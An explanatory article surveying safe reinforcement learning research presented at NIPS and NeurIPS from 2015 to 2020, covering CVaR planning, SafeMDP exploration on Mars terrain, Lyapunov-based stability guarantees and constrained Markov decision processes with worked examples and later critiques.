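# Safe reinforcement learning at NIPS and NeurIPS, 2015–2020

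## Definitions of safety and the first papers, 2015–2016

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. The agent is not told which action is right, but after each step it receives a number, either a reward or a cost. Over many attempts it learns to choose actions that bring more reward or less cost. Safe reinforcement learning adds a limit that the agent must respect, in many versions even while it is still learning. Between 2015 and 2020, much of the theory appeared at the Neural Information Processing Systems conference, called NIPS until 2018 and NeurIPS afterwards.

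Suppose a rover has to explore a patch of Mars without any data on the height of the ground. It can drive one metre up, down, left or right on the map. Agents usually learn about an unknown environment by trying actions, and under a common rule called ε-greedy exploration, the agent takes a random action some fixed fraction of the time. This is harmless in a video game, because the agent can start again after losing. But on the rim of a crater, one of the rover's four moves takes it over the edge, and if the walls are too steep to climb, it will be trapped and unable to use what it has learned.

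Safe exploration means learning by trying actions without breaking the safety limit while learning. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, traced the difficulty to an assumption called ergodicity, which holds that some course of action leads from any state to any other or, informally, that "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". Proofs that an exploration method works tend to rest on this assumption, but most physical systems violate it. A robot helicopter, for example, cannot recover on its own after a crash. Safe exploration became a recognised problem well beyond robotics once *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 research agenda, included it.

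### States, policies and budgets

The papers all model sequential choice as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a starting state x₀, a cost c(x, a) for taking action a in state x, and a probability P(x′ | x, a) that the next state will be x′. That probability depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. For the rover, a state is a square on the map, and the cost of a move might be the energy it uses. Some papers use rewards to maximise, which are negative costs.

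A policy π gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. Its expected total cost C(π) is the average total cost over all the runs that could occur by chance under that policy. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy that minimizes C(π).

A constrained MDP (CMDP) has a second cost signal, d(x), and a budget d₀. In the notation of Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the problem is:

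minimise C(π) over all policies π, subject to D(π) ≤ d₀,

where D(π) is the expected total of d over a run. Suppose d is 1 in every square where the rover might tip over and 0 elsewhere. Then D(π) is the expected number of steps the rover spends on dangerous ground, and d₀ caps it. Keeping the two costs apart lets an engineer state the limit in its own units, without deciding how many watt-hours a tipped rover is worth.

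### Three things "safe" can mean

A budget on expected cost is only one definition of safety, and it allows policies that other definitions forbid. Suppose a policy leads to 100 equally likely missions, with damage of 0 in 95 of them and 20 in the other 5. The mean damage is 1, so the policy meets a CMDP budget of 1. Someone worried about rare bad outcomes will look at the worst 5% of missions, where the average damage is 20, and may well reject the policy. If a damage of 20 means that the rover fell into the crater, a rule that it must never enter the crater excludes the policy.

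*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) counted seven common ways to express such limits. The expected budget is among the most popular, partly because it has the same mathematical form as the ordinary objective. A limit that must hold at every step is much stricter, and researchers with planetary rovers or medical treatment in mind have preferred it. The two are related because the probability of ever entering an unsafe state can't exceed the expected number of steps spent in unsafe states. A budget of 0.01 such steps therefore guarantees at most a 1% chance of entry. This budget is conservative, since a policy that very rarely enters an unsafe state but stays there for many steps can exceed it even when the chance of entry is below 1%.

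*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) lists a wider definition, under which an agent is safe if it acts and generalises in accordance with human desires. The early NIPS papers used only limits that could be written as inequalities.

### Rare bad outcomes: the CVaR paper of 2015

At NIPS 2015, Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, replaced the mean cost with conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure that finance had already adopted. CVaR at level α is the average cost over the worst share α of outcomes. In the example above it is 20 at α = 0.05. At α = 1 it is the plain mean, and as α shrinks towards 0 it approaches the worst cost possible. The formal definition for a random cost Z is:

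CVaR(Z) = the minimum over w of { w + E[max(Z − w, 0)] / α }.

Here w is a candidate cut-off for the bad tail, and the second term is the expected excess over the cut-off, divided by α because only a share α of outcomes lies in the tail. With w = 0 in the example, the expected excess is 1, and dividing by 0.05 gives 20.

The paper's most durable result connects this attitude to risk with errors in the model. It concerns an adversary who can multiply each transition probability by some factor, as long as the product of the factors along any complete path never exceeds a budget η. Chow and colleagues proved that the worst expected cost this adversary can cause equals the CVaR of the original cost at level 1/η. With η = 20, for example, the adversary can raise the probability of the five bad missions from 5% to 100%, and the mean damage becomes 20, the same number as before. The proof is short.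 The adversary's changes reweight whole paths, with weights between 0 and η that average 1, and the most harmful reweighting puts all the weight on the worst 1/η of them. Minimising CVaR therefore also protects a planner against a bounded amount of error in the transition probabilities. Because the adversary has to spread one budget over the whole path, this protection is less conservative than that of earlier robust methods, which allowed the worst to happen at every step.

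To find good policies, Chow and colleagues added the current risk level to the state and ran value iteration, a standard method that repeatedly revises the estimated cost of each state from the estimates for the states that follow. They tested it on a grid of 64 by 53 squares with 80 obstacles, where each move had a 0.05 probability of ending in the wrong square. They planned routes on the original map, then made 20 altered maps by moving each obstacle one square with probability 0.5, and ran 400 trials across them. The policy that minimised mean cost crashed in over 120 trials. The policy with α = 0.11 crashed in 5, and its successful trips cost about 4% more (18.878 against 18.137). The test went somewhat beyond the theorem, which covers only changes to transition probabilities, because moving an obstacle also raises the cost of a previously unobstructed square.

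The algorithm has a flaw that was found eight years later. In *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) built a counterexample with a single decision step in which the algorithm misses the best policy, however finely one divides the risk levels. The agent should choose its policy before the worst reweighting is chosen. The 2015 recursion reverses this order by picking the action in each state after the reweighting is fixed, and the two orders don't generally give the same value. The computed value can then be better than any real policy achieves, so the method can understate risk. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) also treats the optimality claim as refuted. The recursion remains correct for evaluating a fixed policy, the equivalence between risk and robustness doesn't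 depend on it, and the crash counts measured on the grid are valid whether or not the policy was optimal.

More fundamentally, the method plans with an existing map, so it doesn't help a rover that must find the craters by driving around.

### Never entering a forbidden state: SafeMDP

Moldovan and Abbeel had tackled that case in 2012. They required the agent to be able to return home with at least a chosen probability whenever the operator recalled it. Deciding whether any such policy exists is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is known. They therefore imposed a stricter condition that a computer could check, though this required solving a constrained planning problem after every step. They also warned against defining safety by a list of safe states. In one of their examples, the same action in the same state belongs to both a safe and an unsafe policy, because the danger depends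 on how often the agent takes the risk.

In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) returned to lists of safe states. They could do so because they assumed that the agent knows exactly where each action leads. Since transitions involve no chance, repeating an action adds no risk. The agent does not know the safety feature r(s), a number for each state that must stay at or above a threshold h, but it can take noisy measurements of r in the states it visits. There is no task reward, and the goal of their algorithm, SafeMDP, is to identify every state that the agent can safely reach.

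The algorithm needs to start from a safe seed, a set of states known in advance to satisfy the threshold. Each state in the set must be reachable from every other without leaving the set. A single state is enough if it has an action that leads back to itself.

The agent extrapolates from the seed with a Gaussian process, a statistical model of an unknown function that gives a prediction μ(s) and an uncertainty σ(s) at every point. The uncertainty is small near past measurements and grows with distance, at a rate set by a kernel, a formula for how strongly the values at two points are correlated. SafeMDP combines the prediction and uncertainty into an interval, μ(s) ± √β · σ(s), where β is a confidence factor. It intersects each new interval with the earlier ones, so the lower bound l(s) never falls and the upper bound u(s) never rises.

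The method also uses Lipschitz continuity, the property that a function changes by at most L per unit of distance. If the lower bound l(s) minus L times the distance from s to s′ is at least the threshold h, the agent can conclude that s′ is safe without going there. For example, if the lower bound at the rover's square is 5 above the threshold and L is 2 per metre, every square within 2.5 metres counts as safe.

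An agent can get stuck in a state even if that state is above the threshold. In NIPS's published reviews of the paper (2016), one referee asked why an agent that is always in a safe state should need a way back. It needs one because a place like the floor of a crater can be perfectly flat while every exit is too steep. SafeMDP therefore adds a new state to the safe set only if the agent can reach it from the current set in one action and return to that set through states that already count as safe.

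To choose where to measure, the algorithm finds the states it may visit where a measurement as high as u(s) would certify at least one new state as safe. From these states, called expanders, it picks the one with the widest interval between l(s) and u(s). The agent takes the shortest safe path there, measures, updates the model and repeats the process. It stops when no expanders remain or when all their intervals are narrower than a chosen accuracy ε.

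The theorem gives two guarantees, each with probability at least 1 − δ. The first is that the agent never visits a state below the threshold. The second is that, after a finite number of measurements, the agent has certified every state it could safely reach if it knew r to accuracy ε, and none outside the truly safe region. The bound on the number of measurements grows with the size of that region and with 1/ε². Turchetta and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, this was the first full exploration result for MDPs under a safety constraint.

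The theorem depends heavily on its assumptions. Besides the safe seed and the known, deterministic transitions, it needs a bound on how irregular r is as measured by the kernel, a valid Lipschitz constant, bounded noise, and a confidence factor β that follows a particular formula and grows with the number of measurements.

### The test on Martian terrain

The group's experiment used real elevation data from Mars at a resolution of one metre, covering an area of 120 by 70 metres with a hill in one corner and a crater in another. They had in mind the Mars Science Laboratory, a rover that can climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, and set the safety threshold at 25 degrees. Over a one-metre step, that allows a rise of about 47 centimetres, compared with about 58 at the rover's limit. Safety here depends on direction, since a slope too steep to climb may be safe to descend, so the rover could enter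 the crater and be unable to climb out. The group handled this by treating each move as an extra state with its own safety value.

SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 iterations, with no unsafe action. The group compared it with four alternatives, each of which ran for 525 iterations or until its first unsafe action:

| Exploration rule | What happened |
|---|---|
| Safety threshold, no test for safe return | The rover soon reached a state with no safe path to its next target |
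| No safety threshold | The rover crossed the rim of the crater and eventually attempted an unsafe action |
| Random actions | The rover attempted an unsafe action after some exploration |
| Threshold and return test, no expanders | The rover stayed safe but covered only a small part of the area |

These comparisons show quite convincingly that each part of the algorithm has an effect, but not how the algorithm performs against a rival. Two of the NIPS referees complained that the paper used Moldovan and Abbeel's setting without running their method.

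The experiment also follows the theorem less closely than it first appears to. The group fixed β at 2, which aims at safety in each iteration and not over the whole run. They acknowledged this and explained that a guarantee over many steps makes the agent very conservative. For 525 measurements and a failure probability of 5%, the theorem's formula for β contains a term of roughly 238,000, multiplied by a measure of how much the data can reveal about r. Even if that multiplier were only 1, the interval would extend nearly 500 standard deviations either side of the prediction. With β = 2 it extends about 1.4 standard deviations, and a normally distributed quantity falls below such a bound about 8% of the time. The rover's clean record is therefore evidence about a well-tuned heuristic on one piece of terrain. The run also used the Gaussian-process intervals directly to certify moves, and kept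 the Lipschitz constant only for choosing expanders.

The group acknowledged that they had to adjust the model's settings to get both safety and useful exploration. They assumed, for instance, that heights stay correlated over a length scale of 14.5 metres. An engineer with no elevation data for a new planet has no obvious way to choose these settings, and a referee asked about this. Another referee objected that people rarely know the Lipschitz constant of a real problem, that a cautious guess slows exploration, and that a collision with an obstacle is a discontinuity, so no finite constant exists for it.

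The assumption of known transitions is harder to justify. Turchetta and colleagues argued that their framework captures uncertainty about the environment through the safety feature. This is reasonable for a rover that either climbs a slope or doesn't, but much less so for one whose wheels slip in sand, or for any machine that must learn how it responds to commands. Members of the same group took up that case at NIPS the following year, using Lyapunov functions from control theory.

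## Learning with a stability guarantee, 2017–2019

An inverted pendulum is a rod that a motor at its base holds upright. If the motor is weak, it can't bring the rod back up once the rod tips past a certain angle. That angle depends on the rod's mass, which an engineer may know only roughly. SafeMDP can't be used here, because the controller has to learn where its actions lead, and it has to do so without ever letting the rod tip past that angle.

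Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues gave an algorithm for this problem in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017). They cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* when they called safety in reinforcement learning largely open, but they took their tools from control theory. According to Kushwaha and Biron's *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025), the earliest work to combine the two fields was by Perkins and Barto in 2002, who let an agent learn when to switch between controllers that engineers had designed to be stable. Berkenkamp and colleagues wanted the agent to improve the controller itself.

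### Regions of attraction and Lyapunov functions

A region of attraction for a given policy is a set of states where a system that starts in the set stays in it and eventually settles at its goal. For the pendulum, it consists of angles and speeds from which the policy returns the rod to upright. In the 2017 paper, safety means never leaving this region. This definition covers little besides loss of control. For example, it doesn't by itself forbid a self-driving car from hitting something on its way back to the middle of the lane. The region depends on the policy, so a careless update can make a safe state unsafe.

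A Lyapunov function v makes it possible to show that a system settles by checking single steps, instead of following every possible run forever. It assigns each state a number, which is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else. For a mechanical system, energy is often a good candidate, since friction reduces it until the system comes to rest. A level set V(c) contains all states with v(x) ≤ c. If v falls at every step from every state in V(c) other than the goal, the system can't leave V(c), because v would have to rise above c. For continuous dynamics, the system must also converge to the goal, so V(c) is a region of attraction.

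### The algorithm

The algorithm splits the dynamics into two parts:

x′ = h(x, u) + g(x, u),

where u is the action, h is a known model from physics and g is its unknown error. A Gaussian process learns g from noisy measurements. It gives a prediction μ for the next state and an uncertainty σ, and the theory assumes that the truth lies within βσ of μ, for all states and actions at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. If v changes by at most L_v per unit of distance, then v at the next state is at most

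U(x, u) = v(μ) + L_v · βσ.

A computer can't test infinitely many states, so it tests the points of a grid. Let τ be the largest distance from any state to its nearest grid point. The algorithm requires, at every grid point in the level set,

U(x, π(x)) < v(x) − Lτ, where L = L_v · L_f · (1 + L_π) + L_v.

Here L_f and L_π limit how fast the next state and the policy's action can change. The margin Lτ covers the most that the drop in v could shrink between a grid point and the states around it. The algorithm then repeats five steps:

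1. Adjust the policy, using the current model.
2. Find the largest c for which every grid point in V(c) passes the check.
3. List the state–action pairs that start in V(c) and have U(x, u) ≤ c, so that the next state is also in V(c).
4. Drive the system to the pair where the value of v at the next state is most uncertain, try the action and record the result.
5. Update the Gaussian process.

An exploratory action only has to leave the system inside V(c), even if it doesn't lower v, because the current policy can bring the system back from there. The agent can therefore try actions that its policy would never choose.

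### A worked example

In a one-dimensional example, the state x lies between −1 and 1, and an action u moves it to x + u. The policy u = −0.5x halves the distance to the goal, x = 0, at every step. With v(x) = x², the constants are L_v = 2, L_f = 1 and L_π = 0.5, so L = 2 × 1 × 1.5 + 2 = 5. With τ = 0.01, the margin Lτ is 0.05.

Suppose the model predicts the next state correctly but with an uncertainty βσ of 0.1. The upper bound U is then 0.25x² + 0.2, and the check becomes

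0.25x² + 0.2 < x² − 0.05.

This holds only for |x| above about 0.58. If measurements cut the uncertainty to 0.02, it holds above about 0.35. Even with a perfect model, it would fail below about 0.26, because v can decrease only slightly near the goal while the margin stays at 0.05.

The safe seed, a small region where an initial policy already works, must therefore cover the centre. The algorithm counts the seed's states as having passed. If the seed covers |x| ≤ 0.4, then c = 0.16. At an uncertainty of 0.1, the grid points between 0.4 and 0.58 fail, so the certified region can't grow. The agent can't try new actions either, since U is never below 0.2. It can only follow the initial policy and learn from the results. Once the uncertainty falls to 0.02 throughout the interval, every point outside the seed passes and the certified region jumps to the whole interval. The agent may then try any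 action that should land it within about 0.98 of the goal.

### What the theorems promise

Theorem 2 shows that if every grid point in V(c) passes, then with probability at least 1 − δ, v falls throughout V(c), including between the grid points, and V(c) is a region of attraction. Theorem 3 extends the guarantee to the whole learning process. With probability at least 1 − δ, every region the algorithm certifies lies inside the true region of attraction of the policy in use at the time.

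Theorem 4 guarantees that the measurements chosen during exploration never take the system out of the true region and that, after a finite number of them, the agent has certified at least as much as an ideal explorer could. This explorer starts from the same seed, obeys the same safety rule and learns v at the next state to accuracy ε wherever it goes. The number of measurements grows with 1/ε² and with the number of state–action pairs that the ideal explorer could reach.

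All of these results require continuous, deterministic dynamics and a valid β. For Theorem 4, Berkenkamp and colleagues set

β = B + 4s · √(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)),

where s is the noise level, γ is the most information that the measurements so far could have provided, and B bounds how irregular g is as measured by the kernel. Someone also has to supply v and the initial policy. Theorem 4 further assumes that the agent can reach any state in V(c) at will and can solve exactly for the policy with the largest certifiable region. The group admitted that the second task is intractable.

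Their practical version instead trains a neural network to minimise long-term cost plus a penalty for failing the check. A Lagrange multiplier sets how heavily the penalty counts. The new policy can still fail, so the algorithm computes the certified region afterwards and can go back to the old policy if the region has shrunk. This version loses the guarantee of full exploration but is still guaranteed to be safe, provided that β is valid.

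### The pendulum experiment

The group tested the practical version on a simulated inverted pendulum with limited torque. They deliberately gave the algorithm a wrong prior model, a linear approximation with too low a mass and no friction. The best policy for this model pushed too weakly and could recover the real pendulum only from small deviations. The learned policy was a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons each. After 50 data points, the certified region was much larger than at the start and still lay inside the true region of attraction. The learned policy controlled the pendulum far better than the initial policy, and the pendulum never fell during learning.

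This is good evidence that the parts work together, but the run didn't use the β from the theorem. As in the SafeMDP test, the group fixed β at 2 to speed up learning, and they noted that this gives a guarantee for each state separately, not for all states jointly. This matters because the argument for a region of attraction requires v to fall everywhere in the region, and a level set can contain thousands of grid points. Errors at neighbouring points are correlated and the Lipschitz constants add some slack, so the true risk may be small, but the theorem no longer bounds it.

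Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, examined the same shortcut in SafeOpt, a family of algorithms that tune a controller's settings with Gaussian processes. They found that using constants such as 2 forfeits the theoretical guarantee and can produce significant errors even in fairly benign settings. This criticism also applies to the 2017 proof, which roughly follows SafeOpt's. Returning to the proper formula doesn't solve the problem, because the formula requires B, and they argue that engineers currently have no reliable way to derive B from what they know about a machine. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), a longer study by the same group, found that an invalid B can easily lead to safety violations, while a very cautious one can stop exploration altogether.

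The grid is a more obvious obstacle, because its size grows rapidly with the number of state variables. At 100 points per dimension, a pendulum with two state variables, angle and speed, needs 10,000 points, and a drone with six needs a trillion. Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledged this and suggested using a fine grid only where necessary. They also pointed out that the computation need not run in real time, since any certified policy can safely control the system while the next one is being computed.

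### Using the value function as v

In the experiment, the group used the policy's value function as v, so v(x) is the total future cost from state x. Without discounting, v(x) = r(x, π(x)) + v(x′), where r is the cost of the current step, so v(x′) is less than v(x) whenever that cost is positive. The paper mistakenly prints the inequality the wrong way round, as v(x) ≤ v(x′), but the intended claim is correct.

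Discounting causes a more serious problem, and the experiment did use discounted costs. With a discount factor γ below 1 (a different γ from the one in the formula for β), the equation becomes v(x) = r + γv(x′), so v(x′) = (v(x) − r)/γ. This is below v(x) only if

r(x, π(x)) > (1 − γ) · v(x).

At γ = 0.99, each step must cost more than 1% of everything still to come. A positive step cost alone isn't enough.

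The condition can fail badly. Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025), in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, discuss the system x′ = 2x + u with step cost x² + u². The optimal policy stabilises it only if γ is above 1/3. At γ = 0.3, their formula gives a policy under which x grows by about 8% per step, because the agent discounts future costs too heavily to make a stronger correction now.

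If the value function is unsuitable, the 2017 algorithm certifies a small region rather than issuing a false certificate, because it checks that v falls at every grid point outside the seed. But learning doesn't automatically produce a suitable v. As a partial remedy, Long and colleagues add a learned correction to the value function and require v to fall only on a weighted average over several steps. In the example above, an older one-step method certifies stability for γ above 0.809, and averaging over two steps lowers that threshold to 0.623. Long and colleagues also certify neural policies on standard simulated control tasks, but only after training, so this doesn't prevent accidents during training.

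### Exploring only where the goal requires it

SafeMDP and the 2017 algorithm both keep measuring where they are most uncertain until they have mapped the whole region they can safely reach. A rover that only has to reach one rock doesn't need such a map. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, NeurIPS 2019) presented GoOSE (Goal Oriented Safe Exploration), which can be added to an existing algorithm that ignores safety.

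The existing algorithm suggests a state to visit, and GoOSE checks it against two sets. The pessimistic set contains states that are safe, and allow a safe return, even if the unknown safety feature has the worst value consistent with the data. The optimistic set contains states that could still turn out to be safe. GoOSE approves a suggestion in the pessimistic set and rejects one outside the optimistic set. If the suggestion is only in the optimistic set, GoOSE takes measurements at safe states that could help determine whether it is safe. A priority rule decides which uncertain states to learn about first, for instance by favouring those on a short path to the goal. If all states have equal priority, GoOSE explores in the same way as SafeMDP. Its theorem holds for any priority rule, so a bad rule can slow exploration but doesn't affect safety.

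The group generated 800 artificial maps with sides of 20 to 90 squares, and GoOSE needed about 2.5 times fewer measurements than SafeMDP to find a safe path. They then ran 64 trips on maps of 16 places on Mars and added SEO, a 2018 method that doesn't guarantee finding a path even if one exists. The results are relative to SafeMDP:

| Measure | GoOSE | SEO |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements before the first path | 30.0% | 38.4% |
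| Cost of the exploration route | 12.7% | 0.7% |
| Computing time per iteration | 37.8% | 518% |

SEO's routes had a much lower cost because SEO minimises that cost, whereas GoOSE is designed to save measurements. The Mars test also improved on the 2016 one because the group fitted the model's settings to 1,000 noisy measurements from each map, which in reality could come from satellite images. They still set the confidence factor by hand, this time to 3.

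GoOSE keeps SafeMDP's assumption of known transitions. The group suggested that goal-directed exploration could also benefit the analysis of unknown dynamics, but didn't pursue this.

### Which limits later work has eased

*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) combined the two ideas. Its algorithm, SageDynX, learns unknown dynamics only as far as the task requires. It keeps the set of all models that fit the data and executes a plan only if, under every one of these models, the system satisfies its constraints and can end in a known safe set. Among such plans, it looks for one that, under at least one model, passes through a state where the dynamics are uncertain.

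This removes Theorem 4's assumption that the agent can steer anywhere while it is still learning to steer. If the system follows the plan, it reaches the uncertain state and the agent can measure there. If the system strays far from the plan, the agent learns that its model was wrong somewhere along the way. Prajapat and colleagues proved that the agent reaches near-optimal performance in finite time, stays safe throughout with high probability and never needs a reset to a starting state. In simulations of a car with four state variables and a drone with six, the performance gap between SageDynX and an agent with perfect knowledge was about a tenth of the gap for two simpler strategies. For the car, SageDynX computed a control sequence in about 32 milliseconds. It still needs a starting safe set and a known B, and the performance guarantee covers only a finite planning horizon.

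Other work removes the need to supply a Lyapunov function. The 2017 theorem guarantees the largest region only for the given v, and the level sets of a badly chosen v may fit the truly safe region poorly. Yang, Zheng and Li (*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, 2026) computed the largest safe set of state–action pairs directly from the model's uncertainty. Their algorithm alternates between enlarging this set and refining the model, and they proved that both improve until neither can improve further. On classic control tasks, it reached this point within a few rounds without violating a constraint. They also proved that some continuity assumption is necessary, because without one, data from inside the safe set can't enlarge it.

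Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025), in *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, also do without a prior model, and they allow random disturbances. Their method requires the ability to restart the system and at least one control that is known to be safe. They tested it on a simulated object moving in a plane. When each run had to stay safe and end where a restart was possible, each with probability at least 90%, the mean squared error of the predicted safety probabilities was 0.70, close to the maximum of 1, because the agent had gathered no data on most of the controls. Without these limits, the error was 0.002.

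Choosing B has also become less of a problem, at least for tuning a controller's settings. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, estimate B from data with a statistical guarantee and tested their method on a real inverted pendulum. Fiedler and colleagues avoid B by basing safety on a Lipschitz constant and a bound on the noise, which engineers can more often estimate.

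The difficulty with many dimensions is more stubborn, and the grid is only partly to blame. Prajapat and colleagues proved a lower bound on the number of measurements that any algorithm needs, in the worst case, to guarantee near-optimal performance to accuracy ε. For the Matérn kernel, a common choice that the 2017 pendulum model also used, it is proportional to

(s²/ε²) · (B/ε)^(n/ν),

where n is the number of state variables and ν describes how smooth the dynamics are. With B/ε = 10 and ν = 2.5, the last factor is about 6 for two state variables, 250 for six and 100 million for twenty. Particular systems may be easier, but no cleverer way of exploring removes the exponential growth for the whole class. Kushwaha and Biron still list high-dimensional systems among the main barriers to this kind of safe learning. They also found that since 2017 the field has moved decisively towards methods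 that learn a policy without a model of the dynamics.

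## Constrained decision processes, 2018–2020

Stability certificates depend on a model that predicts where each action leads. An agent that learns its policy without such a model can still measure the damage it does. Researchers usually define safety for these agents with a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which requires the expected total damage D(π) of a run under policy π to be at most d₀. This limit is a weaker requirement than a region of attraction, but it allows random transitions, and algorithms can try to meet it with large neural networks.

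### The Lagrangian method

The standard way to solve a CMDP is to put a price on damage. The Lagrangian method merges the objective and the limit into one score to minimise,

C(π) + λ · (D(π) − d₀),

where λ ≥ 0 is the Lagrange multiplier, the price of one unit of damage. For a fixed λ, this is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which each step costs c + λd, so any existing algorithm can work on it. The method raises λ if the resulting policy exceeds the budget, lowers it if the policy has budget to spare, and repeats.

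In their 2018 paper, Chow and colleagues objected mainly that the policy is safe only once training has converged. While λ is too low, the policy can far exceed the constraint limit, and an agent that learns in the real world has to carry out these intermediate policies. They added that the alternating updates can be numerically unstable and that a good starting value for λ is hard to guess.

The main competing method was Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam, Held, Tamar and Abbeel presented at ICML in 2017. CPO extends Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), an algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. Within that limit, CPO searches for a better policy that should also meet the budget. Chow and colleagues accepted that CPO scales well and keeps the policy safe during training, but objected that its convergence is hard to analyse and its technique is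 hard to apply to other algorithms.

### A limit for every state

Their own method starts from a baseline policy π_B that already meets the budget, which serves as the safe seed. It turns the budget for the whole run into a separate limit at each state. The tool is again a Lyapunov function, but whereas Berkenkamp and colleagues used one to show that a system returns to its goal, here the function L(x) bounds the damage still to come from state x. It must be zero at the end of a run and at most d₀ at the start. In every state in between, it must satisfy

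d(x) + (expected L at the next state) ≤ L(x)

when the agent follows the baseline.

Any other policy that satisfies the same inequality in every state also meets the budget. Adding up the inequalities along a run cancels every value of L except the first, so the expected total damage is at most L(x₀), which is at most d₀. The inequality is also linear in the policy, because the expected L at the next state is an average over actions, weighted by their probabilities. Finding the best permitted action probabilities in a state is therefore a small linear program, which computers solve quickly.

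The obvious choice for L is the baseline's own expected remaining damage, but this leaves a new policy very little freedom. Chow and colleagues therefore add an allowance ε to the damage at each step before computing L. In each state, the new policy can then exceed the baseline's expected damage, as measured by L, by up to ε. If the allowance is the same everywhere, its largest possible value is

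ε = (d₀ − D(π_B)) / E[T],

where E[T] is the expected length of a run under the baseline. With a budget of 5, a baseline damage of 1 and 40 steps, the allowance is 4/40 = 0.1 per step. Suppose that in some state the baseline's action has an expected damage of 2.0 and a shortcut has 2.4. The new policy can take the shortcut with a probability of up to 0.25, since 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1.

The allowance can also vary between states. Maximising its sum over all states puts the whole allowance on the state that the baseline visits least, because an allowance there uses the least budget. A constant allowance is less extreme, and the group used it for their neural networks.

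In safe policy iteration, each improved policy becomes the new baseline, and the algorithm computes a new L and a new allowance. A variant, safe value iteration, updates the cost estimates and the policy together.

### What the 2018 paper proved and what it observed

The proofs cover exact planning, where the transition probabilities are known and there are few enough states to list. In that setting, every policy that safe policy iteration produces meets the budget if the first one did, and the objective cost never rises from one policy to the next. Chow and colleagues guarantee an optimal policy only when the baseline is already close enough to one, which is hard to check without knowing the optimal policy.

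The algorithm could get stuck once a policy uses its whole budget, because the allowance is then zero and expected damage can't increase at any state. The best change might be to accept more risk at one crossing and less at another, but the algorithm can't make that trade because the limits apply to each state separately.

For larger problems, the group estimated L with neural networks and trained another network to imitate the solutions of the linear programs. Errors in any of these networks can violate the inequality, so the proof no longer applies and the evidence that these versions are safe comes from experiments.

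The experiments used a grid of 25 by 25 squares, where the agent had to reach a destination in as few moves as possible. It could move through obstacles, but each step on one counted as one unit of damage. Five per cent of moves went to a random neighbouring square. The group averaged each result over 20 trials.

In the planning tests, the share of squares with obstacles varied from 0 to 0.5. Safe policy iteration and safe value iteration met the budget at every density. Safe policy iteration also performed well throughout, but safe value iteration performed worse as obstacles became denser. Two older conservative methods were also safe but barely improved on the starting policy. The Lagrangian method was near-optimal at most densities, but as density grew it had numerical problems and began to exceed the budget. Solving the problem exactly with one large linear program took over 9,500 seconds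 on a 60 by 60 grid. The reported averages imply about 1,500 seconds for safe policy iteration and 5,000 for safe value iteration.

In the learning tests, the obstacle density was 0.3 and the budget was 1 or 5. The agent received either its position or an image of the map. The new algorithms achieved good returns, in some cases close to those of agents with no safety limit, and once they found a safe policy, their later policies stayed safe. The Lagrangian agents often had lower returns and exceeded the budget more during training, even though λ was chosen by an extensive search. Adjusting λ during training gave similar or worse results.

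These tests only partly support the method, because the group started the agents from a random policy to make the task harder. That policy might not meet the budget, so the agents could do too much damage before they found a safe one. The experiment therefore shows that the algorithms tend to stay safe once they have found a safe policy, but safe exploration requires them to be safe from the start.

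### Why the Lagrangian method has no duality gap

Apart from the complaint about its intermediate policies, the Lagrangian method fails to reach the right final solution for many optimisation problems. The duality gap is the difference between the best value of the constrained problem and the value found by optimising the multiplier. It is reliably zero only for problems with a suitable structure, such as convex ones.

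A CMDP isn't convex in the policy. Suppose a rover passes two junctions and earns a reward of 1 only if it turns left at both. A policy that always turns left earns 1, and one that always turns right earns 0. Averaging their action probabilities gives a policy that turns left half the time at each junction. It earns 0.25 on average, which is less than 0.5, the average of the two original policies' rewards.

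Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, avoided this difficulty by describing a policy through its occupation measure,

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σ γᵗ · P(the agent is in s and takes a at time t),

where the sum runs over all times t and γ is the discount factor. This is the discounted share of time that the agent spends on each state–action pair. The total reward is the sum of r(s, a) · ρ(s, a) over all pairs, divided by 1 − γ, so it is linear in ρ. The same holds for every cost. Moreover, any average of two occupation measures is the occupation measure of some policy. For the rover, the average describes runs of which half reach the second junction, and all of those turn left there. A policy that turns left with probability 0.5 at the first junction and 1 at the second produces exactly this, and it earns 0.5.

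The problem can therefore be rewritten as a linear program. The curve of best achievable reward against budget is concave, so each extra unit of budget adds no more reward than the last. At any point on this curve, there is a straight line that touches it and never passes below it, and the slope of that line is the optimal multiplier λ. The proof also needs Slater's condition, which requires some policy to meet every constraint with some margin. Paternain and colleagues concluded that the duality gap is zero under this condition and with bounded rewards.

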